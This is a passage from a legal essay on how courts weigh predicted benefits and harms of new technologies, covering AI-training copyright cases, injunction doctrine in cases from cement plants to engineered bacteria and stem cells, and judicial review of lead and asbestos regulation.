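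The judges accepted that training was an "intermediate step" that made the purpose of Ross's use slightly different, but they called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and so did Ross. The evidence of competition was also unusually direct. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms had switched.

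The judges' point about necessity has the most bearing on public benefit. Ross could have written its training questions from the ten million free opinions, but the memo writers used headnotes because they were "an easy way" to frame questions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges wrote, as Brinsa reports. If the copying was only convenient, the public could have had the search engine without it, so wider access to the law and the progress of AI did not depend on it.

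The Third Circuit was harder on Ross than Bibas had been about how much it copied. Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had thought that even a headnote quoting an opinion word for word could be copyrighted. The Third Circuit left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes in the case did so.

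### When public benefit did count

Five months before it ruled against Ross, the Third Circuit accepted a public-benefit argument about access to the law. In *ASTM v. UpCodes* (April 2026), the court noted that ASTM, a nonprofit that writes technical standards for materials and products, earns about 70% of its revenue from selling them. Lawmakers often make these standards binding by naming them in a statute or regulation without reprinting the text, so a builder can face penalties for breaking a rule that does not appear in the public code. UpCodes, a for-profit company, put the adopted standards online for free, and ASTM sued.

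The Third Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to order UpCodes to take down ASTM's standards while the case continued. It found that UpCodes was likely to prove fair use, because its copying served "the distinct objective of making the law freely accessible", according to *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information*. UpCodes had copied whole standards, but governments had adopted them in full. The trial judge had found the effect on ASTM's market "at best equivocal", according to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. UpCodes posts only versions that governments have adopted, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that these are usually not the latest editions.

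The Third Circuit then told Thomson Reuters and Ross to explain what *UpCodes* meant for their dispute. Ross relied on it heavily at the oral argument in June. But Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user, and the intellectual property law firm Sterne Kessler observed that ASTM lost because it failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market.

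Both defendants cited access to the law as a benefit. UpCodes had to copy to provide it, because a paraphrase of a binding rule may not state the same rule. Ross's users were reading opinions that were already free. The *UpCodes* ruling does rest on a forecast, since a standards body that loses enough sales may write fewer standards. The ruling is preliminary, so ASTM still has a chance to prove that this will happen. Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* also argues that the judges distorted the law by treating free access as barely commercial when UpCodes sells tools built around it.

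### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Ross's software did not write anything, and both courts stressed that they were not ruling on *generative AI*, which produces new text, images or other material. Copyright owners still saw the decision as a warning to generative AI companies, a view Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance expressed in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Fifteen law professors had supported Thomson Reuters, arguing in Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues' *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (2025) that fair use requires a justification for the copying.

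In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to the court's own language, and a lawyer can state a point of law accurately in only a limited number of ways, though Bibas had answered that there are many.

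Brinsa takes a middle position, arguing that the decision is not about ChatGPT but that its method will spread. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately. A chatbot developer should find the finding about direct competition easier to avoid, because a general-purpose assistant does not do the same job as any particular novel. The remark about ease is harder to answer. A developer can plausibly say that no collection of free texts would train an equally good model, but this shows only that it needs the books, not that it needs to use them without paying.

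### Two judges and the same kind of copying

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, but they disagreed on most other issues.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He doubted that any developer could ever show that it needed to pirate a book it could have bought, which is another form of the Third Circuit's point about ease.

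Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". This mixes technological importance with the copyright sense of "transformative", which even a trivial product can meet. His ruling does not depend on the phrase, because he had a separate reason to find that the use had a different purpose, which was that Claude was not giving users copies of the authors' books. But the phrase is about as close as an American judge has come to treating AI's importance as a reason to allow the copying.

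The authors feared that the model would help people produce a flood of competing books. Alsup quickly dismissed this concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more such books. He said that copyright law does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, over Meta's Llama models. But he wrote that in many circumstances it would be illegal to train generative AI on protected works without permission. He also rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching a child to write, because a child who learns to write does not become a product that one person can use to generate countless books in very little time.

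The authors lost because of the arguments and evidence they chose to present. They argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but tests could not get more than about 50 words out of it. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, as Alsup had, and Blackmun's argument about Betamax royalties has the same weakness. Bibas had counted just such a market against Ross, though Ross's use was not transformative. Chhabria thought the authors' best argument was that competing books would flood the market, but they offered almost no evidence for it. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had not affected the authors' sales. Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only those thirteen authors and did not mean that Meta's conduct was lawful.

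### Market dilution

Under Chhabria's theory of *market dilution*, a model learns from a set of books, its users publish many new ones of the same kind, and the original authors sell less because readers have more to choose from. The usual copyright complaint is that people obtain a copy instead of the original, but in dilution nobody gets a copy. Dilution is a prediction about harm, and a difficult one to make.

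Suppose that readers buy 100,000 new mystery novels a year from 100 novelists, so that each novelist sells 1,000 copies. A developer trains a model on the novelists' earlier books, and other people use it to publish 900 new mysteries, none of which copies a plot or a sentence. If readers buy the same total as before and each AI-written book sells a tenth as well as a human one, the 900 books together sell as many copies as 90 human ones. Each novelist then sells 100,000 ÷ 190, or about 526 copies, down almost half from 1,000. If the AI-written books sell only a hundredth as well, each novelist still sells about 917.

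So the size of the harm depends on how willing readers will be to buy AI-written books, which may change with each new model. Some of the harm might also have occurred without the copying. Suppose the developer had trained only on books that are out of copyright, and the resulting mysteries sold a twentieth as well as human ones. Each novelist would then sell 100,000 ÷ 145, or about 690 copies. Each novelist lost 474 sales in the first version, but would have lost 310 of them anyway, so only 164 were due to copying the novels.

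This is the same subtraction that reduced Ross's public benefit, and it seems fair to apply it to both sides, so that developers can claim only the benefits that depend on the copying, and authors only the losses that do. A single novelist would have even more trouble showing a loss, because removing one book from the training data would change almost nothing. Authors who sue as a group can avoid that problem, much as NRDC did by adding up its members' small risks of skin cancer.

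Chhabria expected the effect to vary. He thought it might hardly affect famous writers but could keep an unknown one from ever finding readers. The fear has some basis, since Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day in 2023 amid concern about AI-written books. The limit shows that people were producing such books, but not that other authors' sales fell.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had adopted the theory the month before. In its May 2025 report on generative AI training, the Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory". It reasoned that the statute tells courts to consider any effect on the potential market, and that the speed and scale of AI output created a serious risk of dilution. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing material went beyond the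 established limits, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. The report was a pre-publication version and does not bind judges, and the White House dismissed the Office's director the day after it appeared. Alsup's reply to the theory, that copyright prevents copying and not competition, is still serious, because before generative AI judges had little reason to treat lawful new books on the same subject as a harm.

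### Would copyright stop the technology?

Meta told Chhabria that the public interest would suffer if developers could not train on protected text without paying. He called the suggestion that adverse rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous", reasoning that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars and would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them. Chhabria had no more proof of this forecast than Meta had of the opposite, but later events tend to support it for large developers.

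Alsup let the plaintiffs in *Bartz* sue over the pirated copies on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, and Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works. Statutory damages run from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and $72 billion. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that month and left final approval for a hearing in 2026. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and received no licence for future training. It had announced $13 billion in new investment three days before it announced the settlement.

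Ross had no such financial reserves, and the cost of defending itself forced it to close before any judge had ruled on fair use. Requiring developers to pay for training data may therefore do little to slow AI as a whole but determine which companies can build it. Ross's warnings about America's position in AI would have been more persuasive if it had limited them to small developers.

### Courts without fair use

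European judges have less room for this debate because their copyright laws list specific exceptions rather than an open-ended defence like fair use. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German song lyrics, which its models had memorised and could reproduce. EU law has an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of works), but the court held that it did not cover storing the lyrics in a model. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator was not itself an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The courts reached different conclusions about what a model contains, but neither had to decide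 whether AI's future benefits could excuse the copying, because legislators had already made that choice when they wrote the exceptions.

### What higher courts may still decide

Getty got permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy, and the Munich ruling was also open to appeal. In the United States, Ross ordinarily has until December 28, 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case. The Third Circuit's ruling did not end the lawsuit, because Bibas had left the remaining headnotes and the possibly expired copyrights for trial. *Bartz* settled before any appeals court could review Alsup's view of training. Chhabria's ruling left undecided a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them, so it was not a final judgment and the authors ordinarily could not appeal it at once. The disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria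 over dilution therefore did not go straight to the Ninth Circuit.

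## Injunctions: stopping a technology before the facts are in

A lawsuit over a new technology can take a decade, as the two against Google did, which is often longer than it takes to release an organism or build an industry. A request for an injunction may therefore be a judge's only chance to prevent a predicted harm, but it usually comes early in the case, when the judge knows least.

### The four-part test

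A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction in an American federal court must meet the test set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must show that

1. the plaintiff is likely to win the case ("the merits"),
2. the plaintiff is likely to suffer *irreparable harm* without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not put right,
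3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favours the order, and
4. the order is in the public interest.

The test for a permanent injunction, which a court considers after the plaintiff has won, is nearly the same as for a preliminary one. In *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006), a case about an online marketplace that had infringed a patent, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeals court's general rule that patent owners who win get an injunction. They must still show that they have suffered an irreparable injury that money cannot compensate, that the balance of hardships justifies an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that money may be enough when the patented invention is only a small component of a product and its owner is using the threat of an injunction to demand a high fee. A technology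 that infringes a patent can therefore stay on the market if the infringer pays.

Courts consider the harm that opponents predict in the second part of the test. They consider the benefits that a developer predicts in the third part, as the developer's loss if it has to stop, and in the fourth, as the public's loss.

*Winter* concerned the Navy's sonar training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. Environmental groups sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), as the collider's opponents had. The act requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of major actions in advance, but it does not forbid an agency to do harm once it has studied the effects. The lower courts had held that plaintiffs with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice John Roberts called this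 too lenient, because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing.

Almost any activity could cause irreparable harm. Suppose that 20 new products each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. A judge who stopped products because harm was possible would stop all 20 to prevent, on average, one accident. If harm must be likely, all 20 go ahead. That is sensible if the accident is a warehouse fire, but much less so if it is an epidemic. Under the second part of the test, however, judges assess how probable the harm is before they compare its size with the benefits.

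Roberts did not need to decide whether harm to the whales was likely, because he thought the Navy's interests plainly outweighed it. One of the two restrictions still in dispute made the Navy switch off its sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards instead of the Navy's own limit of 200, which increased the shutdown area more than a hundredfold. The Ninth Circuit had called the predicted damage to training "speculative" because the Navy had never trained under such rules. Roberts replied that defendants almost always lack that experience when an order changes what they do, and that the judges should have deferred to the officers' specific predictions.

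The plaintiffs therefore had to show that their forecast was likely, while the Navy's forecast received deference. Much of that deference was due to the Navy's military expertise, so a private company could not count on the same treatment. Roberts also noted that the Navy had trained with sonar there for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. His remark leaves some room to argue for more caution with a new technology. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, would have kept a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal case can make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

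### The cement plant that paid to continue

Oscar Boomer and his neighbours owned land near a cement plant outside Albany, New York, that sent out dirt, smoke and vibration. They sued for nuisance, the legal wrong of interfering unreasonably with someone's use of land. The New York Court of Appeals decided the case, *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, in 1970. The trial judge had estimated the plaintiffs' total permanent loss at $185,000, while the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people.

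New York courts had followed a rule of granting an injunction whenever a nuisance did substantial damage, even if the injunction would cost the defendant far more than the nuisance cost the plaintiff. In an earlier case, the court had ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a stream because it harmed one farmer, whose losses were small. Applying that rule in Boomer would have closed the cement plant at once, which none of the judges wanted.

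Judge Matthew Jasen, in dissent, wanted an injunction that would take effect in 18 months unless the company had found a way to control the dust. Judge Francis Bergan, writing for the majority, refused to make the outcome depend on research. The plant already had the most modern dust controls available. Better ones would depend on the whole cement industry, at home and abroad, and no one could be sure they would arrive in time. If they did not, a judge would find it hard to shut one plant for the industry's failure. Meanwhile, the threat of closure would push the company to pay the neighbours whatever they asked.

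The majority granted an injunction that would end once the company paid for all past and future damage. Bergan thought the risk of having to pay would encourage cement makers to look for cleaner methods. Jasen predicted the reverse, because a company that had paid once for the right to pollute would have no further reason to stop. Jasen's argument was stronger for this plant, since reducing the dust would not have recovered any of the money, but Bergan's made more sense for plants whose neighbours had not sued yet.

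The neighbours eventually received about $710,000, nearly four times the first estimate but still a small fraction of the plant's value. The comparison also left out everyone who had not sued. Jasen cited evidence that fine dust was among the most dangerous kinds of air pollution, and Bergan answered that public health agencies remained free to act. Congress soon gave them more power to do so by passing a much stronger Clean Air Act in December 1970. The plant kept running for decades, and a later owner replaced its old kilns in the 2010s, when regulators were pressing cement makers to cut emissions. This supports Bergan's view that one lawsuit was a poor way to control air pollution, but it does not show that an 18-month deadline would have failed, since nobody imposed one.

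### The first engineered bacteria outdoors

Some bacteria that live on plants produce a protein on which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on a potato field. They hoped these bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and protect crops from frost, which was costing American farmers more than $1 billion a year. Nobody had yet deliberately released an organism carrying recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have cut and joined in a laboratory.

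The experiment needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The D.C. Circuit recounted the history in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). In October 1982, NIH's scientific advisers supported the plan by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The Berkeley scientists then cut the number of test sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the advisers approved the revised plan by 19 votes to none. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends and others sued that September. In May 1984, a week before the planned start, a district judge halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release.

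The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order against the Berkeley test without finding that the bacteria were dangerous. A congressional report had described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", and NIH's own 1976 environmental study had warned that ending the experiments could not call back an organism that had spread. Yet the advisers' record covered the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, which said that few would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, and did not address what those few might do.

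Judge J. Skelly Wright treated the lack of the required review as the irreparable injury, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that ecological damage was likely. They had to show only that NIH would probably lose on the law and that the release would happen before anyone had done the review. Wright lifted the wider ban on other releases because NIH might still review each of them properly.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but worried about the delay. The Foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then sued, holding up an experiment he considered vital. He thought it would be "a national catastrophe" if such delays crippled genetic engineering.

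Advanced Genetic Sciences, which had a similar product for strawberries, applied to the Environmental Protection Agency. The EPA (1985) examined the question that NIH had skipped. It concluded that the altered bacteria would have no competitive advantage outside the plot, and that the number drifting onto nearby plants would be far smaller than the number of natural bacteria already there. It approved a test on 2,400 strawberry plants covering a fifth of an acre, surrounded by a 15-metre strip of bare soil. The Foundation challenged the permit and lost in March 1986 (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). The EPA then suspended the permit after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof.

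Both tests took place in April 1987. Webster's *Release Also Frees Scientist* describes Lindow's seven-hour drive to the potato field, five years after his discovery. The bacteria reduced frost damage, did not spread far and caused no known environmental harm. No company brought them to market, but growers later used a natural strain for a similar purpose.

The opponents' fears did not come true, but that does not show that Wright was wrong, because his ruling depended on NIH's failure to examine the risks. The injunction caused only part of the almost three-year delay before Lindow's test. In hindsight, farmers lost little from the delay, since the product failed commercially. A longer head start might have given it a better chance, though growers and shoppers would still have been wary of engineered bacteria.

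### Roundup Ready alfalfa

In 2005 the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) lifted its controls on an alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. Bees carry alfalfa pollen between fields, and conventional growers feared that the engineered gene would get into their crops and that they would lose organic and foreign customers. In February 2007 a district judge ruled that APHIS had not taken the "hard look" that the National Environmental Policy Act requires, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Geertson Seed Farms v. Johanns* (2007) notes. He then banned nearly all new planting until the agency had written a full environmental impact statement. More than 3,000 farmers had already planted about 220,000 acres, and he let them keep their fields under conditions meant to limit the gene's spread.

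Monsanto appealed the ban but could not dispute the violation, because the government had accepted that ruling. In June 2010 the Supreme Court sided with Monsanto 7–1. According to Dorsey & Whitney (2010), a law firm, the decision requires judges to apply the traditional test strictly in NEPA cases. An injunction is no longer the normal remedy for a missing study, which weakens the reasoning Wright used against NIH.

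The Environmental Law Reporter's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) summarises the main objection to the judge's order, which stopped APHIS from allowing even limited planting. The growers could not show that limited planting would injure them, since APHIS might permit the crop only in places far from their farms. If it permitted something more dangerous, they could sue again. The judge could also have protected them by just cancelling the 2005 decision. JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed* (2010) quotes Justice Samuel Alito calling an injunction "a drastic and extraordinary remedy". Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, saying that the judge had good reason to doubt whether APHIS could enforce limits on planting, and that the gene might spread before anyone could sue.

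Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010) explains that, even after Monsanto's victory, the alfalfa remained illegal to plant until APHIS complied with NEPA. The agency finished its environmental impact statement in December 2010 and lifted all controls the next month, almost four years after the first ruling. Opponents sued again and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013). APHIS had concluded that the alfalfa was not a "plant pest", so the agency had no legal power to restrict it, whatever the study found about pollen or weedkiller.

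The growers' forecast was fairly accurate. In 2015 government scientists reported finding the engineered gene at about a quarter of the wild-growing alfalfa sites they identified in three western seed-producing areas. China, which had not approved the crop, turned away some American hay. These losses are mostly commercial and fall far short of an ecological disaster, but nobody can now remove the gene from the wild plants. Farmers who wanted the crop lost several planting seasons because of the case.

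The government then made such suits less useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Deregulating Genetically Engineered Alfalfa and Sugar Beets* (2013) describes a provision that required the Agriculture Department to issue permits for a crop even after a court had cancelled its approval. Congress let the provision expire within the year. The larger change came in 2025. According to AgbioInvestor's *USDA APHIS Updates GM Deregulation Decision Process* (2025), APHIS no longer carries out NEPA reviews when deciding whether to deregulate an engineered crop, because it believes it has no discretion to weigh environmental effects. If that position survives in court, opponents of a new engineered crop will not be able to challenge its deregulation on the ground that a NEPA review is missing.

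### Seventeen days without stem cell grants

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first obtained them from humans by destroying embryos left over from fertility treatment. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed. NIH interpreted the ban as covering the destruction but not later work on the cells, and in 2009 the Obama administration widened the range of cells that federally funded scientists could use. James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked on adult stem cells, sued. An appeals court held that they had standing because they competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for grants.

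On August 23, 2010, Judge Royce Lamberth issued a preliminary injunction in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. He thought Congress had clearly forbidden the funding. He found that Sherley and Deisher would suffer irreparable harm, since no court could later compensate them for a lost chance at a grant. He weighed this against the harm to patients with diseases such as Parkinson's, which he called speculative because it was not certain that the research would lead to successful treatments.

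NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments on the cells. On September 9, after 17 days, the appeals court suspended the order, and in April 2011 it cancelled the injunction by two votes to one. The majority thought NIH's interpretation of the ban was reasonable. It also disagreed with Lamberth about whose harm was speculative. The government had funded some such research since 2001, so it was unclear how much the new policy would hurt Sherley and Deisher, while stopping the grants would certainly hurt scientists who had already bought equipment and hired staff. Lamberth had believed his order preserved the status quo, but the appeals judges believed the order disrupted it. Lamberth ruled for the government that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013.

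The appeals judges relied on a present loss, the interruption of projects already under way, so they did not need to predict any cures. The judges in *Brana*, the anti-tumour patent case, had similarly treated a promising mouse test as a benefit in itself. Lamberth was right that the cures were uncertain, but requiring certainty would give no weight to any medical research. In 2025 doctors reported that 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving pancreatic cells grown from embryonic stem cells. Private money paid for part of the underlying science, so a lasting federal ban might have delayed the treatment without preventing it.

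### Keeping the choice open

Lamberth and the appeals judges disagreed about whose loss mattered more, as judges often do. In a 2023 essay in the *Washington University Law Review*, Eric Brooks argues that judges should stop making such comparisons at the preliminary stage. After finding a regulation illegal at the end of a case, a judge normally may not leave it in force because it does good, and Brooks sees no reason to allow this earlier in the case. His model is the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to suspend a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The government said the rule would save over 6,500 lives, and its opponents said it would cost billions of dollars and drive hundreds of thousands of people from their jobs. The justices held that the rule was probably illegal and declined to weigh those figures, leaving the choice to elected officials.

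Brooks would replace irreparable harm with *option value*, which is how much freedom a preliminary order leaves the court to choose differently later. Two things would then matter, namely who is likely to win and how much of each decision's effect will become permanent before the final ruling. Let *p* be the probability that the challengers finally win. Let *R* be the share of the effects of allowing the technology that will be permanent by then, and *D* the share of the effects of blocking it. The judge should block the technology when

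p × R > (1 − p) × D.

His own example is a prisoner facing execution whose novel legal argument has a 40% chance of succeeding. Execution is irreversible, so *R* is 100%. Postponing it for a year makes perhaps 5% of the effects of sparing the prisoner permanent. Since 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 is much more than 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, the judge should postpone the execution, even though the prisoner will probably lose.

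Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe whose effects matter over ten years. The court needs one year to decide the case, and the challengers have a 30% chance of winning. If the judge wrongly blocks the microbe, the company can release it a year late, losing one of the ten years. If the judge wrongly allows it, nobody can recall it. The table compares this case with a machine that the company could switch off, and with a microbe whose maker would go bankrupt during the wait.

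| Technology | R (permanent if allowed) | D (permanent if blocked) | p × R | (1 − p) × D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbe | 100% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.07 | Block |
| Machine that can be switched off | 10% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.07 | Allow |
| Microbe whose maker would go bankrupt | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Allow |

For the first microbe, the judge should issue the order whenever the challengers' chance of winning exceeds about 9%. For the machine, the threshold is 50%, because wrongly issuing the order and wrongly refusing it can be corrected equally well, so the judge can follow the better legal argument. This difference is a good reason to treat the release of a living organism differently from the sale of an appliance, even if the judge does not predict a disaster.

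The bankrupt company shows that waiting can have irreversible effects. A delay can end a project, scatter a research team or leave patients to die before a medicine arrives. Brooks accepts that waiting sometimes requires a judge to forbid something that is probably lawful. He also concedes that estimating these percentages involves a value judgment about which effects matter most.

A harder problem is that Brooks's formula treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a year without the first microbe would cost farmers $100 million in frost damage, and releasing it wrongly would do $50 million of damage. Judge Richard Posner's formula for the approach Brooks criticises multiplies each side's irreparable harm by the chance that the law is on that side. If the challengers have a 30% chance of being right on the law, their side comes to 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million and the other to 0.7 × $100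 million = $70 million, so the judge should allow the release. If a wrongful release would do $10 billion of damage, the challengers' figure becomes $3 billion and the judge should block it. Brooks's formula produces the same order in both cases. Brooks would answer that legislators already considered the size of the harm when they wrote the law, but that is doubtful if they wrote it before anyone had imagined the technology.

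Neither formula helps stop a dangerous technology that breaks no law, because *p* in both is the probability of winning the lawsuit. That probability can be high when the danger is small, as it was for the frost bacteria, and close to zero when the danger is large.

Federal procedure offers some protection against losses from delay. A private plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction must normally post a bond, from which the defendant can recover its losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. Judges often set the bond at a token amount for environmental groups, which could not otherwise afford to sue. Even a full bond would compensate only the company, and farmers who lost a crop to frost during the delay would get nothing.

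## How American courts review regulators who act on uncertain risk

Judges have to assess the danger themselves when deciding whether to grant an injunction, but if a regulatory agency has already studied the danger and written a rule about it, they mostly check the agency's work. Companies bring many of these cases, complaining that an agency restricted a product before anyone had proved that it hurts people. The judge must decide whether Congress let the agency act on that kind of risk, and whether the agency had enough evidence that the risk exists.

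Regulators can act on evidence that would be weak in an ordinary lawsuit. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies generally, judges strike down a rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so an agency must have a rational basis for its rule and explain it. Some statutes set a stricter standard, "substantial evidence", which means evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate. An agency can meet that standard even if another reasonable person would draw the opposite conclusion.

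### Asbestos in the drinking water

In *Reserve Mining* (1975), the government was seeking an injunction, not defending a rule, but courts reviewing regulators soon relied on the judges' interpretation of "endangering" in a federal water pollution statute.

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres that closely resembled asbestos, and Duluth and other towns drank the lake water. Workers who inhaled asbestos dust died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was dangerous. The trial judge ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents, which found virtually no fibres from the plant. But a scientist calculated that someone who drank Duluth's water for 18 years would swallow about two-thirds as many fibres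 as an asbestos worker did in four years. He had assumed twice the concentration that the trial judge found, so the corrected figure would be about one-third.

In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit reviewed a trial judge's order that the company's plant stop its discharges immediately. The plant produced 12% of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*. The appeals judges admitted that they could not find that harm was more likely than not. They still found "a reasonable medical concern for the public health", because they considered the consequences of cancer along with its probability. Since the danger was neither proved nor imminent, they gave the company reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close.

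The judges thus used the uncertainty to choose the remedy, whereas under the ordinary burden of proof it would have led them to reject the claim. In 1976 the appeals court upheld an order to close the plant by July 1977 unless the company found a site on land, as Resources' *Another round in the taconite dispute* reported. Appeals continued until 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*, and that year the waste finally began going inland. Later studies of Duluth did not find a clear rise in cancer from the water, but researchers found more mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, than expected among the region's iron ore workers. This fits the judges' view that the plant's dust was a greater threat than its waste water, although the finding concerns workers and not the people of Silver Bay.

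### Lead in petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Two of the three judges who first heard the case agreed and called the evidence "speculative and inconclusive". The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

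Judge J. Skelly Wright, who later wrote the frost bacteria opinion, reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away at the last moment. Because danger depends on both probability and severity, the EPA could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or a greater risk of a lesser one. He described the necessary probability as inversely proportional to the harm. For example, if a 50% chance of 100 poisonings justifies a rule, so does a 0.05% chance of 100,000, since the expected number is 50 in both cases. Taken literally, this would let a regulator act on a minute chance of an enormous disaster, the difficulty the collider case raised. Wright did not have to say how far the principle went, because the EPA had found a "significant" risk of widespread lead poisoning.

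Wright also explained why the EPA could not wait for certainty. Heavy lead emissions had begun only 15 to 20 years earlier, so nobody had yet lived a whole life with them. Everyone breathed the lead, which left no unexposed group for comparison, and scientists could not ethically poison volunteers. People also absorbed lead from food and old paint. The companies wanted the EPA to consider petrol alone, and Wright compared this to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed fourteen. He did not allow regulators to act on "hunches or wild guesses", but they could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and theory if they gave a rational explanation.

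The judges disagreed about how closely to check such conclusions. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) found that the opinions covered the whole range of possible judicial responses. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that judges without scientific training should focus on whether the agency had followed a fair procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough science to tell whether the agency's reasoning made sense, and most courts have followed him.

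Later evidence strongly supported the EPA. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, while refiners roughly halved the lead they used. The 1976 opinion treated 10 to 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood as a trace found in everyone. American health authorities now recommend follow-up for a child at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre (a nearly identical unit). So the scientists both sides relied on had greatly underestimated the danger. Waiting for proof of harm at the levels then considered toxic would have left millions of children exposed.

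### How large must a risk be?

Four years after *Ethyl*, the U.S. Supreme Court set a higher threshold for regulating workplace risks in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene, an industrial chemical, from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies showed that high exposures caused leukaemia, but there was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It estimated that oil refineries that made benzene would spend $24.6 million in the first year to protect 300 workers, or $82,000 per worker.

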